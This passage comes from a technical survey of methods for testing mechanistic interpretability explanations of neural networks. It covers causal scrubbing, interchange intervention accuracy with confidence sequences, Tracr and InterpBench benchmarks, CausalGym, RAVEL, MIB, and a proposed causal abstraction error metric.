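The result is usually a percentage, where 100% means the loss equals that of the intact network and 0% means it equals the network's loss when the labels are randomly shuffled.

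In an example adapted from Redwood Research, a network receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second exceeds 3. Component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C processes the third, which has no effect on the output. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), then under a correct hypothesis A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), B's from (1, 9, 2) and C's from any input, and the network still outputs "yes".

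Now suppose that the hypothesis wrongly calls B irrelevant, and that each number independently exceeds 3 half the time. A keeps the right value, but B's activation now comes from a random input. If the first number exceeds 3, the answer is still correct. Otherwise it is correct only half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. With shuffled labels, the network would be right 62.5% of the time, because both its answers and the labels are "yes" in three cases out of four. Using accuracy in place of loss, the hypothesis recovers

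$$\frac{75 - 62.5}{100 - 62.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the performance. An interchange test on A would give 100% in the same network. Each swap combines the source's A with the base's B, as the correct algorithm predicts, so the score is no evidence about whether B matters. The next section covers a metric that tests such unmapped variables directly.

When researchers call a component irrelevant, they usually mean that it carries none of the information about the current input that the task requires. Few would claim that the network could run with any number in that component. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace the component's activation with one from a random input, rather than with zero or an average. This removes the information but keeps a value that the component normally takes.

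### What the recovered percentages mean

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. Recovery was 88% when the hypothesis included details about where the first two heads get their information, and 84% when it instead included details about the third. With both sets of details, recovery fell to 72%.

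The most detailed hypothesis scored lowest partly because it allowed the most replacements, mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A hypothesis that allows no replacements would recover 100% without explaining anything. Recovery scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses of about equal specificity. Similarly, an IIA has to be read alongside the strength of a combined model.

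The second application was to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appears in a text, a model that later sees "A" again predicts "B". The usual account is that one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses this record to find what followed "A" last time. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. Recovery rose to 86% after Redwood Research revised the account to let the later head match three tokens instead of one and to include several other pathways. The usual account therefore left out a good deal, which the researchers could have missed if they had tested only the heads it includes.

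It is less clear how good 86% is. One author first thought the meaning of these percentages was clear, but later admitted to being confused about it. The same author suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. The low scores contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

### Where the two tests disagree

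*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that causal scrubbing and interchange tests each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects, so causal scrubbing is not simply a stricter interchange test.

An interchange test makes the same change in the network and in the algorithm, and checks that their outputs still agree. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, and only in ways that leave the algorithm's variables unchanged, so it never checks whether changing a variable changes the output. Suppose someone proposes that every component carries the whole input. Such a variable has a different value for every input, so causal scrubbing permits no replacements and the hypothesis passes. An interchange test would require that replacing any one component's value with its value on another input produces that other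 input's answer, which is false in most networks.

Causal scrubbing is also stricter when one component feeds into two others. An interchange intervention gives both the same new activation, whereas causal scrubbing can give them activations taken from different inputs. This can expose a dependence between the two routes that the hypothesis left out. Causal scrubbing takes more computation, however, because the number of routes through a network can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

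The IIA compares outputs swap by swap, while causal scrubbing compares the average loss before and after the replacements, so improvements on some inputs can cancel out damage on others. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* with small programs whose workings they know. One program is meant to add up a list of numbers, but its result is always 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it.

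Half the time, replacing the last number with a random one leaves it unchanged, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases, 1 becomes −1, which lowers the result by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Looking at the loss on each input separately would have revealed the problem. Errors can cancel in this way only if the program makes mistakes, since replacements cannot improve on a perfect program.

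Causal scrubbing and the IIA both check only the final output, so they can accept an explanation with invented steps that do not affect that output. Jenner and colleagues also describe a third method, locally consistent abstraction, which checks whether each step of the algorithm follows correctly from the one before. It catches invented steps, but if a network computes something twice and averages the results, it will often accept an explanation that mentions only one of the two copies.

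### How precise a score of 0.78 is

Suppose an IIA of 0.78 comes from 78 successes in 100 swaps, with each pair of inputs drawn independently. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.78$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval is (0.799 ± 0.083)/1.038, or about 0.69 to 0.85. A rival explanation that scored 0.84 on another 100 pairs would not be clearly better. Testing both explanations on the same pairs usually gives a more precise comparison, because difficult pairs then lower both scores.

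The interval is too narrow if the pairs share inputs. Ten inputs give 90 ordered pairs, but each input appears in 18 of them, so the 90 swaps contain much less information than 90 independent ones.

The confidence interval is also valid only if the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. People often check the score as it comes in and stop when it seems good enough. Each check is another chance for a lucky run to pass the threshold, so the true error rate is higher than 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance of containing the true score at every sample size simultaneously. A researcher can then stop at any point, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid.

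The simplest construction divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes. It gives size $n$ a share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. For any score between 0 and 1, the interval after $n$ swaps is the average so far, plus or minus

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

For 100 swaps and $\delta = 0.05$, $b_n$ is 0.26, so a score of 0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.52 to 1. Being able to stop early makes this range much wider, because the formula (a version of Hoeffding's inequality) allows for the most variable scores possible.

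### Betting against a score

Asiaee's second construction adapts to how variable the scores are. To test whether the true IIA could be 0.9, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets before each swap that the true figure is lower. With a fixed stake of one half, a success multiplies the money by 0.95 and a failure multiplies it by 1.45. If the true IIA is 0.9, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage and, by Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%.

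After 78 successes and 22 failures, the gambler has

$$0.95^{78} \times 1.45^{22} \approx 65$$

dollars, which rules out 0.9. The first construction could not rule it out with the same data. The full method runs such a game for every candidate value, adjusts each stake according to earlier results, and keeps the values against which the gambler has not reached 20 dollars.

Asiaee tested both constructions on smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. To certify that a smaller version matches the original under at least 90% of swaps, the test continued until the lower end of the interval passed 0.90. For the best version with half of the 512 units in one layer, this took 1,141 swaps with the first construction and 64 with betting. In 500 runs of each set-up, including some in which the researcher checked repeatedly and stopped at a favourable moment, the intervals from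 both constructions contained the true score at least as often as their stated confidence level required.

The same experiment shows how much the score depends on which swaps a researcher chooses. This half-size version scored 0.99 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Both scores are correct, so a score is only meaningful when reported with the distribution of inputs and interventions it applies to.

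Asiaee also certified circuits of attention heads for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference that returns when the heads' clean activations replace the corrupted ones. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 prompts. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4%, so the larger circuit's high score doesn't show that the other ten heads are needed. Asiaee's guarantees require bounded scores, so any recovery above 100% counts as 100%, which hides the kind of overshoot that Tanyel and Ayvaz found with DAS.

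### Searching for failures and choosing the best result

A researcher who notices that certain swaps tend to fail may want to try more of them. A plain average would then underestimate the explanation's accuracy, because those swaps would be overrepresented. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the swap's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one.

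Suppose that 1% of the planned swaps are suspicious, and that the researcher follows the plan 70% of the time and picks a suspicious swap 30% of the time. Suspicious swaps then make up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the new sample. Each of them gets a weight of 1/30.7, or about 0.03, and every other swap gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the score for the original plan. Because part of the sample always follows that plan, no weight can become extremely large. The researcher may use all earlier results to decide what to try next, but must decide before seeing the next result.

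This correction keeps the score from being skewed but rarely saves time. In one comparison with borderline scores, certifying an IIA of at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 swaps with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with sampling that concentrated on past failures. Ordinary sampling had the lowest median even for showing that an explanation scored below 0.70, at 88 swaps compared with 118.

Selecting the best of many results is a separate problem. A search over 12 layers and 7 token positions produces 84 scores. Suppose every site has a true IIA of 0.70 and the researcher tests each with 100 independent swaps. Each site has about a 5% chance of scoring 0.78 or more, but there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 84 will. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates, here 0.05/84, or 0.0006 per site. The alternative is to state that the interval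 does not account for the selection and is therefore too optimistic.

The same applies to any choice that depends on earlier swaps, including which inputs to place in a well-explained group and how to revise a hypothesis after a low causal scrubbing score. Testing the final choice on fresh inputs avoids this problem. However, that test would not have shown that the direction carried only o3, because more swaps would only have narrowed the interval around 0.78.

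## Checking the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

A test of explanations can reject a correct explanation or accept a false one. To measure how often either happens, researchers need networks whose correct explanation they already know. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a language model trained in the ordinary way. Even the best-studied mechanisms, such as the attention heads behind the two-name task in GPT-2 small, were found using the same methods that need checking. Liu and Chen dealt with this by planting wrong pathways in ordinary models, while other researchers build the entire mechanism.

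### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and an operation that averages values from selected positions becomes an attention head. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input "xacx", the compiled model works in two steps:

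1. An MLP block writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. The stream here has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the 0-or-1 value and one holds the fraction. A researcher can therefore check whether a method finds each variable in the right place.

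Compiled models are tidier than trained networks, since most of their weights are zero and their variables never share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seemed to store each token's target position as one number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for every possible position. Even this limited training had made the program an inexact description of the model. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

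### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training produces a network with ordinary-looking weights and a chosen structure. The researcher decides in advance which components should stand for which variables, then trains the network on swaps as well as on ordinary inputs. Let $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when $V$ takes its value from source $s$. The loss is

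$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(H,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L,b,s,\Pi_V)\big)$$

where $H$ is the algorithm, $L$ the network and $\Pi_V$ the set of activations assigned to $V$. DAS uses nearly the same loss, but it freezes the network and trains the alignment, while this method fixes the alignment and trains the network.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a network that computes "and":

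$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \quad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

A positive $y$ means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. The intended algorithm stores $x_1$ in $h_1$ and $x_2$ in $h_2$. Copying $h_1$ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should therefore make both variables 1 and the answer "true". The hidden values become 0.45 and 0.5, so $y$ is −0.05 and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. One training step on this swap raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and the constant to about −0.95, with small changes to the output weights. The same swap then gives $y$ = 0.13, and all 32 swaps succeed.

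A zero loss guarantees that the algorithm, reduced to the one variable being swapped, is an abstraction of the network. The guarantee doesn't cover components that stand for no variable, because training never intervenes on them. Suppose a network computes $3x+2$ by adding three units, which hold $3x$, $x+2$ and $-x$, and only the first stands for a variable. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, copying the first unit from the source run into the base run gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, the correct answer for 4. But copying the second unit instead, which is supposed to be irrelevant, changes the answer from 5 to 8.

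Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this happens in practice. Networks they trained with the loss above passed every swap on the validation data, yet components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. They therefore added a strictness loss,

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(L,b,s,U)\big)$$

where $U$ is a component with no assigned variable and $y_b$ is the right answer for the base. It penalises the network whenever replacing an unassigned component changes the answer.

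The resulting benchmark has 86 small transformers. The algorithm is a compiled Tracr program for 85 of them and a simplified circuit for the two-name task for the other. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based models in detail, after training each until it passed all swaps of both kinds on validation data. Replacing unassigned components with their average values also left the output unchanged, but setting them to zero changed it. The known circuits may therefore be slightly incomplete, although setting components to zero is an unreliable test.

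### Whether the results carry over

The weights of these models are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights of Tracr models are. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by intervening on connections, on their own models, Tracr models and ordinarily trained models. After they removed the parts that ACDC rejected, the accuracy of their models tracked that of ordinarily trained models more closely than the accuracy of Tracr models did.

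They then compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network to keep, although an earlier comparison had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

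These rankings may not hold elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and this would handicap any method that relies on a single gradient. The small gradients also weaken their argument that a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones, since a method could fail here because of the gradients and still work on a language model. A method that succeeds here may also fail on a language model, which performs thousands of tasks where each of these models performs one. The benchmark's components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so it cannot test whether DAS finds the right direction inside one.

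### CausalGym and its control tasks

The alternative is to use ordinary models and score methods by something other than agreement with a known mechanism. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, do this for grammar. Their sentence pairs include "The author near the senators", which requires "is", and "The authors near the senators", which requires "are". If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right continuations of the base and source, $p$ gives the original probabilities and $p^*$ the probabilities after a one-direction intervention, the score is

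$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p^*(y_b)}\right)$$

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, and the patch changes these to 0.2 and 0.6, the score is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. An intervention with no effect scores 0. For each layer, Arora and colleagues take the score from the part of the sentence where the method works best, then average these scores over layers.

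In Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74, linear probes 3.66, the difference between class averages 3.17 and a random direction 0.03. Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks used for probes to test how well each method could produce an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, and adjusted its score for success at this. The adjustment lowered the score for DAS to 3.34 and raised the score for probes to 4.24. Probes had the higher adjusted score in all six models with 160 million parameters or more, and DAS had the higher one in the three smaller models.

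The claim in the paper's abstract that DAS outperforms the other methods is true only of the unadjusted scores. Even those scores overstate its lead, because the code contains swapped token positions, which Tanyel and Ayvaz found. The control tasks measure how easily a method can impose new behaviour, not whether the direction it finds on the real task is the one the model uses.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the rest

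RAVEL tests whether an intervention changes the attribute it targets and leaves other attributes unchanged. For example, if the base is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, an intervention on the continent should change the answer to "Asia", while an intervention on the country or language should leave it as "Europe". Copying the whole state at the city's name would give "Asia" in all three cases, so it would pass the first test but fail the other two.

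*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in a larger benchmark, with prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under intervention and half about another one, so an intervention that changes all the attributes or none of them scores about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS averaged 75% for the continent, 63% for the language and only 58% for the country.

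### MIB's two tracks

Besides RAVEL, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers the two-name task, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues keep some of the test data private, so researchers must submit their circuits or alignments for scoring.

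The circuit track compares methods that rank a model's connections by importance. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, the share of the behaviour it preserves is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection patched. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. They report the average of $f$ over circuit sizes, which rewards parts that help the task, and the average of $|1-f|$, called the circuit-model distance, which is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model.

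They also trained one model with a known circuit for the two-name task, in the manner of InterpBench. On that model, they could score each method by the probability that it ranks a true connection above a false one. The results can be set beside those for ordinary models on the same task:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
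|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, values from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, gradients averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Patching each connection was the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the failure. The simple gradient method did reasonably well on this circuit but poorly on InterpBench's 16 models, so the rankings depend on the model even where the circuit is known. The columns also measure different things, because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the connections the model relies on.

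The other track tests whether methods can locate a variable. In the multiple-choice tasks, for instance, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. If the right option is fourth in the base and second in the source, and the source uses different letters, replacing the base's position variable with the source's should make the model output the base's second letter, while replacing the answer variable should make it output the source's correct letter.

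The figures below are IIAs for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The methods in the two middle columns learn which coordinates to swap, but not new directions.

| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions: answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
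| Science questions: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on almost every variable. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because DAS is the only method here that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its directions. It trains on the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so its lead is weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

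The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative because their features went through the same selection procedure as the model's ordinary dimensions, which isolates the effect of the choice of coordinates. Mueller and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and variable, and in all of them the autoencoder features scored lower than the ordinary dimensions when averaged over layers. They used publicly available autoencoders, and better-trained ones might do better.

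No method found convincing evidence of a carry. In Gemma, every score was at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry or may represent it non-linearly. They also write that beating these baselines will require "genuine progress". Sutter and colleagues' disputed finding of a carry in Llama is a reason to doubt that claim, because their map apparently made the connection itself.

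### More accurate or more flexible?

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a public competition. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report entries from three teams in the circuit track and one in the variable track. Combining the rankings of several circuit methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Circuits can have a high average $f$ and still behave very differently from the full model. On the two-name task in Gemma-2, one of MIB's own baselines reached 3.20, so on average its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

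The team in the variable track extended DAS in two ways. One version passed the features through a small neural network, and a simpler one passed them only through tanh, a function that maps numbers to between −1 and 1. In Llama, the tanh version raised the RAVEL averages from 75 to 84% for the continent, from 58 to 70% for the country and from 63 to 72% for the language. The neural network version did about equally well. Gains on the colour questions were smaller. On the carry, the tanh version scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

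Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can find variables that the model does not have, as the theorem on unrestricted maps implies. Some details count against this as the explanation for the gains here. If flexibility alone produced them, the neural network should have beaten tanh by a clear margin. Arad and colleagues also report that the network was active only during training. If the final swap used an ordinary rotation, the network may only have helped the search find better directions.

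Better tuning could also explain some of the improvement, because MIB did not search exhaustively for its baselines' best settings. The competition's results cannot separate these possibilities. Running the same methods on a model with random weights, and on control tasks like CausalGym's, would show how much of the gain the methods can produce when there is no real variable to find.

### Thirty metrics and ten systems

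The benchmarks so far mostly compare methods for finding explanations. In July 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compared more than thirty metrics for judging a finished explanation. It used ten simulated systems, each with an agreed high-level account. For example, the gas laws describe a gas of interacting particles, a set of equations describes the size of a population of predators and prey, logic gates describe a microprocessor's transistors, and a sorting program describes a Tracr transformer. For each system, the paper also provided false accounts, made by deliberately breaking the model, the explanation or the mapping between them.

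Metrics that compare only outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not reliably separate the true accounts from the false ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction did much better, but not all of them caught every error. The paper proposes the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which in the notation of the earlier sections is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

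Here $D$ is the distance between the two models' values for the high-level variables under comparison. A perfect explanation scores 0. The CAE differs from the IIA in three respects:

- It can compare any of the algorithm's variables, and not just the output.
- It sets variables to values drawn from their whole range, several at a time, instead of copying values from another run.
- It sometimes overwrites unmapped variables, the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant, with random values. The algorithm's prediction stays the same, so any resulting change in the system counts as an error.

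One of the paper's small test cases shows why the last difference matters. The explanation is a chain in which $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines $Y$. The system has two further variables, $a$ and $b$, which are normally 0, and it computes

$$y = m \ \text{or}\ (a \ne b)$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ are both 0, $y$ equals $m$. Every swap of $m$ then gives the predicted output, so the IIA is 100%. Now set $m$, $a$ and $b$ independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability:

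| m | a and b | Predicted output | Actual output | Error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | different | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The CAE is 0.25. If only half the samples disturbed $a$ and $b$, it would be 0.125, so the CAE depends on how often the researcher tests the unmapped variables.

In another case, the system computes $m = 2x$ and $z = m + 3$, while the explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Copying $m$ from a run with $x = 3$ inserts 6 into the system and 9 into the explanation, and both then give $z = 9$. The IIA is again perfect. Setting $m$ to 6 in both exposes the error, because the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. However, a mapping that multiplied the system's $m$ by 1.5 would make the explanation correct, so the mistake is in the values it assigns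 to $m$ and not in the structure of the algorithm.

Across six such cases, the IIA detected two of the false explanations. The CAE detected four without its test of unmapped variables and all six with it. But the same researchers designed both the metric and the cases, and two of the cases require a test of unmapped variables. Among the ten larger systems, only a logic circuit and a gene network have unmapped variables, so these systems offer little further evidence for that test.

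About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the false explanations, but rare errors take more. In sorting programs compiled with Tracr, one explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to the length of the list. An explanation that is wrong on 1% of inputs has only a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 random tests, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 tests.

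Applying the CAE to a language model would raise a further problem. If the hypothesis is that one direction carries gender, all the other dimensions of the residual stream are unmapped. Overwriting them with random noise would destroy the rest of the sentence's content, so even a correct explanation would fail. Taking the replacements from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, would disrupt the model less, but it would miss the backup route in the example above because $a$ and $b$ are 0 on every ordinary run. The chain from $X$ to $M$ to $Y$ correctly describes what the system does on ordinary inputs, so this counts as a miss only if the explanation also claims to describe what the system would do if something disturbed $a$ or $b$.
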